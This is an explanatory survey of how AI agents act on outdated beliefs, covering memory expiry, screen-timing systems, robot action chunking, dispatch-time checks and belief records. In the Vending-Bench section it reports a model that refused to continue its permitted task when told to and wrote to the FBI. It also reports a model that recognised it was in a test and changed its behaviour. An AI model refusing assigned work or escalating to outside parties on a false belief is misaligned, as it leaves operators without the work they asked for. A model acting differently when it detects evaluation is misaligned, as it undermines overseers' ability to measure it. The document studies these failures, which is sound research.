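An agent can apply an expiry date without access to the source, but the date can only reflect how long facts of that kind usually last. Ren and Zhang tested expiry on 49 tasks, with ten attempts each and changes at irregular times. When notes expired after two attempts, the agent succeeded in 69.6% of attempts after a change, at an average cost of 113 per success over all ten attempts. When notes expired after four, the cost fell to 91, but success after a change fell to 65.8%. An extended version of certificates reached 89.1% at a cost of 59. It also reported to the agent which facts had changed and replayed saved steps, so checking alone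 may not account for all of the advantage. An agent could recheck expired facts instead of deleting them, but if it had thousands, it would have to decide which to check first.

Versioning keeps each old fact along with the period when it applied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the memory contained it. If Ana's phone number changed on Monday and the agent learned this on Thursday, the two times show why it called her old number on Tuesday.

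A model can answer incorrectly when its memory returns old versions of a fact alongside the current one. Murshed compared two memory systems on 468 questions about facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Both systems put the same record first every time, but one also returned older versions, which the other had overwritten. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3 percent of the questions correctly with the system that overwrote old versions and 32.7 percent with the one that returned them. When each record showed its year, both scores were 98.3 percent.

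Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. Replacing one unrelated statement with an old version of the fact reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 44.6 percent for a small Qwen2.5 model and to 87.8 percent for a larger, newer Qwen3 model. The old versions often matched common knowledge and the new ones were invented, so the models may have given the old answer because it was familiar.

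A memory system also has to use the validity marks it stores. In a test on 150 facts, Graphiti marked most of the outdated ones as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first only 35 percent of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83 percent. Even then, versioning can't detect a change that nobody reports.

An agent can also store no answers and solve every task afresh. This avoids stale memories but takes the same effort whether or not anything has changed. In StaleWorld's stable worlds, effort per success was 207 for the agent with no memory and 87 for the agent with certificates.

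Checking is cheaper than solving afresh if

cost of checking < probability that the answer still holds × (cost of solving − cost of reuse)

If solving a problem takes 200 units of work, checking a stored answer takes 10 and reusing it takes none, checking saves work as long as more than 5 percent of stored answers still hold. The saving disappears when an answer depends on very many facts. In a separate simulation by Ren and Zhang, answers that combined many values took as much work to check as to work out again.

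## Changes between looking and acting

A fact can become outdated between sessions, or in the seconds an agent takes to decide how to act on it. The time between an observation and the action based on it is the observation-to-action gap. Most phone users have seen a page change during this gap, when an advertisement loaded above a link they were about to tap and pushed the link down, so that they tapped the advertisement instead.

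Language agents have long gaps between looking and acting because the model must first process the screenshot and generate its answer. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs, and gaps of 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. If something relevant on the screen changes once a minute on average, it will change during about one in ten gaps of 6.5 seconds. Taking a fresh screenshot at the start of each step doesn't prevent this, because most of the gap comes after the screenshot.

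### Stale actions and badly timed looks

Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually take a screenshot, reason, act, wait for a fixed time and take another screenshot. This can go wrong in three ways. A stale action suited the screen the agent saw but no longer suits the screen when the action runs. A premature observation shows the screen before it has finished responding to the last action, such as a half-loaded page. Needless waiting is the time that passes after the screen is ready and before the agent looks. Su and colleagues combine them in one formula for the time wasted on a step:

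wasted time = idle time + c × (1 if the observation is premature) + c × (1 if the action is stale)

Here c is the time lost when a step is wasted. Suppose c is 10 seconds and the screen is ready 2 seconds after each action. An agent that waits 5 seconds wastes 3 seconds per step, while one that waits 1 second sees an unfinished screen and wastes 10. A stale action adds another 10 seconds in either case.

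A fixed wait works well only if screens take about the same time to settle after each action. On OSWorld, the screen settled within 1.22 seconds after half of the actions, but took more than 15.8 seconds after 1 percent of them. Waiting 15.8 seconds every time would almost always be long enough, but the agent would sit idle for an average of more than 13 seconds per step after the screen had settled.

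### NightWatch

Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, replaces the fixed wait with a second, much smaller model that watches the screen continuously. The main agent stays as it was. Software compares ten frames a second, and when enough pixels change, the small model answers fixed questions about the screen, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared. It gives each answer a probability, and simple rules turn these probabilities into three interventions:

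1. While the agent is reasoning, NightWatch interrupts it if the probability of a new dialog box, error message or page reaches 0.5. The agent starts the step again from a new screenshot.
2. Just before an action runs, NightWatch compares its target with the same area in the agent's screenshot. If the probability that the target has gone, changed or disappeared behind something reaches 0.8, it voids the action and the agent decides again.
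3. After an action, NightWatch wakes the agent once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds and the probability that it has settled reaches 0.99. The longest possible wait is 10 seconds.

The third rule requires more than a still screen, because a page can pause halfway through loading. The researchers therefore trained the small model on recordings, which showed whether a still screen changed again within the next second.

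In one test, the agent had to click a cyan square in a game where the squares kept changing places. The agent took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then an orange square had taken the cyan square's place. NightWatch voided the click, and the agent's next click hit the cyan square.

The researchers ran 100 OSWorld tasks and 49 tasks on web pages that change by themselves, three times each, with two agents. All rows except the last are for OSWorld.

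| | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, fixed waits | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch | Qwen3.8-27B, fixed waits | Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task outside reasoning | 197.4 s | 132.7 s | 190.2 s | 111.9 s |
| Share of time wasted | 16.3% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| Steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| Steps where the screen changed before the action | 17.4% | 8.3% | 17.2% | 11.8% |
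| Success | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| Success on changing web pages | 39.5% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

For MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the larger agent, time outside reasoning fell by 33 percent and the share of wasted time by 53 percent. Total time per task fell by only 8 percent because the agent spends most of it reasoning. The table overstates how common stale actions were because it counts any significant change on the screen, even far from the click. With fixed waits, changes at the target itself affected only 1.2 percent of MiMo's clicks and other targeted actions, compared with 0.8 percent with NightWatch.

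The evidence that NightWatch raises success is weaker. The OSWorld differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the smaller agent did no better on changing web pages. The larger agent's success rate there rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, which is seven more successes in 147 attempts, but the share of tasks it solved at least once didn't change. When the researchers rebuilt the fixed-wait loop in their own software, it scored 33.3 percent, so two versions of the same baseline differed by more than this gain.

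NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent reasons. The larger agent failed 21 of the 49 web tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. On these tasks, it spent about nine seconds generating text for each action, and the message or game position it needed had often disappeared by then. Restarting the agent's reasoning gives it a newer screenshot but doesn't give it more time to respond.

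### Robots that plan several movements at once

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models are too slow to produce each movement separately, so they produce a sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. In Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, a chunk has 50 movements and covers one second. The number of movements in a chunk is the prediction horizon, and the number the robot makes before switching to the next chunk is the execution horizon.

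A long execution horizon gives smooth motion, but the robot responds late if something moves. A short one lets it respond sooner, but consecutive chunks may not fit together. For example, if one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, switching between them makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can steer it into the obstacle.

In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. A robot had to pick up a cube and carry it to a plate while a person repeatedly put a hand in its way. The researchers varied the time between the end of one planning computation and the start of the next, and ran 20 trials at each setting.

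| When the robot plans again | Picks up the cube | Avoids the hand | Completes the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| After 0.17 seconds | 15% | 90% | 15% |
| After 0.83 seconds | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| After 1.5 seconds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| When the scene changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Frequent replanning disturbed the fine movements needed to grasp the cube, while infrequent replanning left the robot unable to avoid the hand, so no fixed interval worked for both parts of the task. In the last row, a small detector compares the current camera image with the image used to make the current plan. If they differ enough, the robot replans at once. Otherwise, it keeps to the longest interval. Control theorists call this event-triggered sampling. With the same method, the robot placed an object on a moving plate in 85 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the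 best fixed interval. But the researchers trained the detector on recordings of these tasks that included disturbances, so it may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

### Planning while the robot moves

Planning also causes a delay, called the inference delay. If planning takes a little over 100 milliseconds and the robot moves every 20, it has time for five or six movements before the new chunk is ready. The robot can stand still until then, but this makes it move in bursts, and its surroundings may change during each pause. If it keeps moving instead, it will have left the position for which the new chunk was planned.

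Black, Galliker and Levine's method, real-time chunking, keeps the robot moving and makes the new chunk fit the old one:

1. While the robot carries out one chunk, the model starts planning the next from the latest camera image.
2. The software estimates from recent delays how many movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready.
3. It fixes the start of the new chunk to those movements, since the robot will make them anyway.
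4. The model fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly. It stays close to the old plan at first and is freer to depart from it later in the chunk.

The team tested this in 480 trials of tasks such as lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce how quickly the robot completed its work, whereas a robot that paused to plan became slower. At these delays, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake badly enough to trigger a safety stop. The fixed movements in real-time chunking still can't adjust to anything new. In Wu and colleagues' trials with the moving hand, a robot using this method avoided the hand 95 percent of the time but picked up the cube only 15 percent of the time.

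The original method needs extra computation for each chunk, which lengthens the delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated delays during training, so the model learned to continue from movements already under way. This cut the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, and the robot built boxes and made espresso about as well as it did with the original method.

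Longer delays are harder to handle. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four methods on a simulated robot arm. At a delay of 20 movements, the success rate of the original real-time chunking fell from about 75 percent to 20, while that of the best method fell only from about 70 percent to 58. The best method adds a small second model that adjusts every movement using the newest image, so the robot can respond before the next chunk arrives.

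Planning more often helps only if the new plan is different. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* that one version of a model barely moved the arm at the start of each chunk. When it planned again too soon, the scene had barely changed, so it produced the same slow start and the arm never got moving. With an execution horizon of 10 movements, policies that paused to plan picked a cube off a conveyor belt in 20 percent of trials, while those that planned while moving did so in 60 to 75 percent. Faster planning did not help if the chunks joined badly. Each real-robot result rests on only 15 to 20 trials, so small differences between methods mean little.

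### Decisions for later today or next week

Hours or days can pass between an agent's decision and the moment someone carries it out. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30. The assistant picks the best one within walking distance. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that, from 19:50, work at a substation will cut off power to every area the substation supplies, including the restaurant's district. The choice was right at 13:05, and no research at that time could have revealed the problem.

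If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the user acts is

e^(−λ × age of the evidence at the decision) × e^(−λ × time from decision to action)

Checking the evidence just before deciding makes the first factor 1 but doesn't change the second, which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling. Suppose a fact changes once every ten days on average, and an agent plans an action for three days from now. With day-old evidence, the fact has a 67 percent chance of still holding when the agent acts. With fresh evidence, the chance rises to its ceiling of 74 percent. If the plan depends on two such facts that change independently, the ceiling is 55 percent.

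Only later information can improve on this, and it has to reach the agent while the plan can still change. The researchers' system keeps a ledger of open decisions, each with its alternatives, a deadline for changing it and the relevant background facts. When the agent makes a decision, it also writes three to eight watch conditions describing events that would spoil the plan, such as a power cut at the substation. The software checks each news item against these conditions. If an item matches, the agent reconsiders the decision before its deadline.

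In a test with 128 invented decisions, half of which later news should have changed, an agent that received no news was right 50 percent of the time. Matching news against the text of the decision delivered 62 percent of the important notices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made the right final choice in 78.9 percent of cases. Adding watch conditions raised the share of important notices delivered to 92 percent and the share of right choices to 91.4 percent. Matching against all the background facts delivered every important notice, but also 89 misleading ones, compared with 20 for watch conditions. Claude did about as well with either method, but a smaller model, Ministral 8B, did better with watch conditions.

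The smaller models often misjudged when a change applied. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan whose related disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all of these plans. The notices were short and clear, so real news would probably be harder to match and interpret.

### Checking at the moment of action

The general remedy is to check the environment again at dispatch, just before the agent's software carries out the action. Outsiders can exploit the gap between looking and acting, so the check also matters for security. It is less obvious what the check should compare. Su and colleagues tested one method that cancelled a click whenever enough pixels had changed. With this method, the larger agent scored 33.3 percent on changing web pages, lower than its 39.5 percent without any check, mostly because the method didn't distinguish harmless refreshes from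 changes that mattered.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied the same problem in a database. Suppose an agent wants to publish a set of data that has passed validation and is at version 17. Before it can do so, another program makes a change that raises the version to 18. The change may be a harmless audit note, or it may record that the data has now failed validation. The researchers compared several checks:

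- The software reads the data, checks it and then sends a separate command to write. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, this failed in every dangerous case, just like writing without a check.
- The database writes only if the version is still 17. This prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but it also blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still safe.
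- The database writes only if the data still meets stated conditions, such as having passed validation. This prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the safe ones.

The last two methods work because the database checks and writes in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between. A separate check is still much better than none. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 percent of attempts with a separate check resulted in unsafe writes, compared with 66 percent of attempts without a check in one busy setting.

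Checking conditions protects only against dangers that somebody has written down. The researchers tried five others, such as a program starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete, and the check missed all five every time. A version check caught three. The solution for the file was to make both programs lock the same database record before acting, so that neither could act during the other's check.

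The harness also has to supply the version number. When the software used the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models miscopied the number, and the wrong number sometimes matched the new version. When the software used the number the harness had recorded when it read the data, the same tests produced no unsafe writes.

An agent can combine the two methods by treating a new version as a reason to check the conditions. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to refund 80. If the refund limit has changed to 90, the agent can go ahead. If it has changed to 50, or somebody has already paid the refund, the software must block it. If only the customer's display name has changed, the agent just updates the name.

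Many actions can't be combined with their check into a single indivisible step. NightWatch takes about a quarter of a second to check a click, and the screen can change again in that time. If the system receiving the action supports it, an agent can attach the condition to the action itself. For example, an order to buy shares at no more than 50 each will not go through if the price rises to 55 before the order arrives. Otherwise the agent can delay the action's effect. *REVISE* (2026) describes a system that holds back the effects of tool calls until it has checked them against every revision since the attempt began.

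After an action is blocked, the agent still has to recognise that the situation has changed. Zheng and colleagues tested small models on blocked actions that would have been unsafe to repeat. When the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2 percent of the time. When it included the failed condition and the current value, they retried 1.6 percent of the time.

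## How language agents corrupt or cling to their own beliefs

In most of the cases so far, the agent lacked the evidence it needed because it had not looked, or had looked too early. An agent can also receive the right evidence and still end up with a wrong internal model. Suppose a hotel guest has a card that correctly gives her room number as 412. She can go wrong in three ways:

- She overwrites a correct record. At breakfast she tells a waiter "421" by mistake, and from then on she remembers 421.
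- She shows belief inertia, which means keeping an outdated belief despite contrary evidence. Reception moves her to room 305 and hands her a new card, but she still goes up to 412.
- She falls into the human equivalent of context poisoning, in which a false statement spreads through an agent's summaries and goals and the agent later reads it back as fact. She puts 421 in her calendar and texts it to her husband. When she starts to doubt the number, the calendar and her husband both confirm it.

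### Maps that get worse during exploration

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models explore simulated flats and write down a map after every step. Each flat had three connected rooms, six squares by six, with four objects in each. The agent started with the names of the objects and the number of rooms, but no locations. It could turn, walk to an object in view and look at the quarter-circle ahead, and it had at most 20 steps. Each of the 100 layouts had a text version, in which a look returned phrases such as "chair, front-left, near", and a vision version, in which it returned a picture.

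The main map covered every object the model had seen so far, with its coordinates and the direction it faced. The model also wrote a separate map of what it could see at that moment. From these maps the researchers calculated three scores:

- Perception is the accuracy of the current view for objects that have just appeared for the first time.
- Stability is the share of checks in which the main map's entry for an object seen earlier was no worse than one step before.
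- Correctness is the accuracy of the main map at the end.

The table gives the scores of the two best models as percentages.

| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, vision | Gemini 3 Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, position | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Perception, facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Stability, facing | 96.7 | 90.8 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
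| Correctness, position | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Correctness, facing | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Correctness, overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |

Even when the environment was described in text, the recorded position of an object became less accurate in about a third of the checks. Not all of these changes are mistakes, because the text gives distances only as ranges, such as more than two squares and up to four, and a sensible revision can sometimes move an estimate further from the true position.

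When GPT-5.2 worked from pictures, its score for object positions fell from 72.4 percent when it first saw the objects to 42.0 percent in the final map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often replaced correct entries with wrong ones. Overwriting may not explain the whole drop, because objects missing from the map also lower the final score, and GPT-5.2 often stopped exploring too early.

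The models then answered questions about the flat, such as where the lamp is in relation to the sofa. GPT-5.2 scored 72.0 percent in text but 46.0 with pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.5 in text but 57.3 with pictures. Three people who tried five flats in each version did better with pictures, scoring 96.4 percent compared with 86.7 in text. With instruments such as protractors, they scored 99.0 percent in both.

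When given the correct map, both models scored about 95 percent in both the text and picture versions, so their trouble was in building the map. Part of that trouble was where they chose to look. When GPT-5.2 worked from observations that a simple exploration program had collected, its score rose to 90.4 percent with text but only to 57.1 percent with pictures.

Models did slightly worse when they had to write out their own map before answering, which suggests that a written map doesn't capture everything a model knows. Still, models with more accurate maps tended to answer better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.65.

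### Objects that moved

In another test, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the agent had finished exploring. The agent kept its record of the first visit and had to explore again to find out what had changed.

For an object that had moved, they measured belief inertia as follows:

inertia = cos θ × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

θ is the angle between two lines from the object's true new position, one to the model's old estimate of its position and the other to the model's new estimate. d is the distance between the two estimates, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that had not moved. The score is high when the new estimate is wrong in the direction of the old one and still very close to it.

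Suppose a lamp moves east from square 0 to square 6, and σ is 2. If the model's new map puts the lamp at 1, the two lines point the same way, so cos θ is 1 and the inertia is e^(−1/8), or 0.88. If the map puts it at 5, the inertia is 0.04. If the map overshoots to 7, the inertia is very slightly negative. A model that makes errors in random directions should average about zero.

For an object that had turned, inertia is the share of cases in which the model gives the same facing direction as before. The table multiplies position inertia by 100. Both missed changes and false alarms lower the scores for identifying changes.

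| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, vision | Gemini 3 Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Identifying turned objects | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Position inertia | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Facing inertia | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |
| Steps taken after seeing the last changed object | 0.55 | 0.18 | 6.20 | 3.23 |

Poor perception partly explains the facing scores for vision, which look like extreme stubbornness. A model that can't tell which way a chair faces has no good reason to change its record. In the first exploration, GPT-5.2 judged facing correctly only a third of the time, when guessing among four directions would be right a quarter of the time.

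Position inertia is harder to explain by errors in perception. GPT-5.2 judged positions in pictures slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro did, yet its inertia was more than twice as high. The two models therefore seem to differ in how they revise their maps, not only in how accurately they perceive positions.

### Ignoring evidence in plain text

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, ruled out visual errors by studying agents that work entirely in text. They collected 100 cases from the ALFWorld household chores in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. In a typical case, the agent sees a knife on the table and then sets off to find one.

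At three points in each case, the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. Before the agent acted, the model had no strong leaning. After the action, but before the result arrived, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result shifted this leaning only slightly, and on average the model still favoured the wrong answer. The agent had formed an expectation of what its action would do, and a plain statement of what had happened did not overturn it.

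When the researchers added a description of the true state, the models leaned towards the correct answer and completed more tasks. Some of the gain may have come from other facts in the description. The models were small and the researchers had selected cases of failure, so the experiment shows what happens during such a failure but not how often larger models fail this way.

Agents can also cling to beliefs about how their tools work. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9", so that they had to discover by trial what each one did. Between tasks, seven names switched to different tools. Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.67 calls per task that relied on a name's old meaning, compared with 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

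One such call is reasonable, because three quarters of the names still work and the call reveals the change. Repeated calls are better evidence of inertia. They did not always lead to failure, since Claude Sonnet 5 completed every task in this condition.

A stored list of tools reduced Qwen's outdated calls to 2.05 per task but increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. Toh and colleagues suggest that a stored list can lock in old entries if the agent doesn't update it well.

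The agents also missed what the evidence implied. Suppose "fn_a" used to read files but now lists folders. If the agent's notes give "fn_b" as the old name of the folder tool, then "fn_b" must now do something else, so it is a good name to try next. An agent that knew all the old names could follow this chain to find any missing tool within six extra calls, and would need about four on average per switch. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 18 extra actions per switch. It could not always have followed the chain, because it had not identified every tool before the first switch, but the researchers found that agents generally didn't discover the method.

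### Gemini and the missing tea

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue in a public stream called Gemini Plays Pokémon. At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In remakes of the game, the guard instead wants TEA, an item that doesn't exist in the original.

Comanici, Bieber and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemini 2.5*, Google's report on this family of models, that the agent several times became convinced that it needed the TEA and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it. The error began in training, where the model had learned about several versions of the game. Failed searches could not disprove the belief, because the item might still be somewhere the agent had not looked.

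Such an error could persist in several parts of the harness. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play. This copy was supposed to catch false beliefs, but it sometimes caused a fixation itself.

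A goal, a summary and the critic's comment might all mention the TEA. If all three repeat one guess, they are no better evidence than the guess alone, just as a stored copy of the warehouse sensor's report adds no evidence to the original report. Once the original turns are no longer in the context, the agent cannot tell that the three statements share an origin.

Comanici and colleagues call this context poisoning and report that it could take a very long time to undo. In one case, the agent kept walking in and out of a house, hoping to make a guard move. The map of explored areas was less prone to this problem because the harness filled it in from the game's own data.

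For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The model avoided several of the earlier false beliefs, but the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few important places. The instruction removed one source of errors but did not change how errors spread.

### The vending machine that would not close

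Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine for months. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email and told a helper program to put them in the machine. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run a small error about a delivery grew into a delusion:

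1. The model believed that its order had arrived and told the helper to stock the machine. The goods were still on their way, so the helper reported errors.
2. The model also thought that it would fail after ten days without sales. The actual rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then sent emails announcing that it had closed the business.
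3. The daily fee continued. Since the model believed that the business was closed, it treated the fee as theft and wrote to the FBI.
4. When the harness told it to continue, it refused because "the business is dead". It still had $476.

The model assumed its emails had closed the business, but they had changed nothing in the simulation. Each new fee was evidence that the business was still open, yet the model took it as further evidence of a crime.

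The models responded to failure in different ways, but most failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email. They sometimes arrived later that day. The agent could have recovered by waiting for the email that announced the delivery, or by checking the stock again. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered more than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed. It noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, and it began selling again.

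### Newer models

These runs are from early 2025, and newer models can keep a simulated business going for much longer. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' sequel to its original benchmark, covers a full year and scores the final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5. The company estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The balance also depends on pricing and bargaining, so it doesn't measure how often a model lost track of its stock.

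When Claude Fable 5.2 took the same test, it recognised it and recalled details from the original paper, according to Andon Labs' account, relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. The model was right that it was in a test, and the test does include bankrupt suppliers, but the discounts would still have helped it earn simulated money.

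*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the remaining errors more closely. In its simulation, one agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 machines for 180 days, with a shared warehouse, deliveries that take about three days and a charge for every visit to a machine. The researchers ran each of five models three times and compared them with a program that restocks by fixed rules. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, by 309,000 yuan to 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

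In one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites on day 170, and the software rejected all 49 of its instructions. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but there weren't enough of the products it wanted to send, and an order was still on its way. This resembles the mistake about deliveries in the original test, but Kimi K3 ended the day and waited for the order.

GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an error and then repeated it. On day 163, it tried four times to send out four units of a product when only three were left. After the rejections, it sent the three. On day 168, it gave the same four impossible instructions and made the same correction. The agent had a notebook that would have preserved a correction, but it didn't apply the lesson in its next plan.

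In another run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. It ordered 80 more units of one product when it had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none during that time. The cause may have been poor planning rather than a wrong belief about the stock. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents can switch to worse actions while their reported beliefs remain correct. Shi and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't claim they are common.

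### What causes these failures

Limited memory may contribute to these failures, because an agent can't use evidence that has dropped out of its context, but Backlund and Petersson argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the average day on which the context filled up and the average day on which sales stopped.

That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its context took an average of 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. But even a high correlation would not prove that a full context causes failure, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its context and stops selling in fewer days. The other evidence against limited memory is stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to sell for an average of 51 days after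 its context was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could keep more text. Forgetting could still explain why GLM-5.3-Flash repeated its impossible instructions.

Poor perception explains many of the errors agents made with pictures in the simulated flats, especially errors about which way objects faced. But it can't explain why an agent that has read that a knife is on the table still goes looking for one.

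Another possible cause is self-conditioning. A language model continues the text in front of it, so its own earlier mistakes can make similar ones more likely. The search for the TEA and the letter to the FBI both fit this explanation. A direct test would replay such a run with only the agent's false statements removed, but none of these studies did that. Past errors don't always prevent improvement, though. When Wang and colleagues added the true state in the household chores, the agents did better even with their earlier text left in place.

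Weak revision best explains the household failures, in which the evidence was recent, legible and still in the context. Yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified nearly all the changes in the text version of the flats. Both models had been told to look for changes, whereas the household agents were doing a chore. They are also much larger than the household agents' models, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model.

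## Explicit belief records for language agents

A language agent can have the right evidence in its context and still act on an outdated belief. One proposed remedy is an explicit belief record, a separate account of the current state that the agent updates after every step and reads instead of its history. Detectives do something similar when they keep a list of who is still a suspect and why, separate from what may be hundreds of pages of case notes.

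A belief record can greatly reduce how much an agent has to read. If each step adds 200 tokens to the history, an agent that rereads everything processes 20,000 tokens at the hundredth step and about a million over all hundred steps. With a record that stays at 500 tokens, it would process 50,000 in total, plus whatever updating the record takes. The agent also no longer has to work out at every step which of several conflicting entries still holds, and a person or a program can check the record for mistakes. In theory, an agent with a correct belief state can discard its history and still make equally good decisions.

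But this holds only if the belief state is correct, and in most designs a language model updates it. If a detective has thrown away her notes and crosses the culprit off her list by mistake, she may never suspect that person again.

### One search, four records

Suppose an agent has to find a mug and put it on the desk. The mug is equally likely to be on the countertop, in the cabinet, in the drawer or in the sink. The agent takes three steps:

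1. It looks at the countertop and sees no mug.
2. It opens the cabinet and sees only plates.
3. It goes to the sink, which is full of soapy water, and sees a handle sticking out.

The agent has an 80 percent chance of seeing a handle if the mug is in the sink and a 20 percent chance if the mug is in the drawer, because pans have handles too. If both locations were equally likely beforehand, the Bayes filter gives a probability of 0.8 for the sink and 0.2 for the drawer once the agent sees a handle.

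Four systems from 2026 would record this search differently. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences with certainty labels. Progression of States, by Luo and colleagues, uses a structured list of facts and what remains to be done. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers that a neural network has learned to produce, and Chattopadhayay and Halder use exact probabilities. The mug example is invented, so the table entries are illustrations.

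| System | Record after three steps |
|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | Almost certain: the countertop has no mug. Almost certain: the cabinet holds only plates. Confirmed: a handle is sticking out of the sink. Probable: the mug is in the sink. Possible: the mug is in the drawer, which I have not opened. |
| Progression of States | Facts: the cabinet is open and holds plates (seen at step 2); the mug is in the sink (inferred, confidence 0.8). Goal: mug on the desk. Still to learn: where the mug is. Still to achieve: moving it to the desk. Current focus: where the mug is. |
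| LAMB | A list of 4,096 numbers for the shared evidence, and eight more lists for competing hypotheses, each with a weight. Hypotheses that put the mug in the sink should have most of the weight. |
| Belief-State Engine | Countertop 0, cabinet 0, drawer 0.20, sink 0.80. |

In Agent-BRACE, one model updates the record and another chooses the actions. The belief model reads the goal, the previous record and the latest observation, then writes a new list of claims, each with one of seven labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". It doesn't receive the agent's last action, so the observation has to make clear what happened. The acting model receives only the goal, the record and the latest observation.

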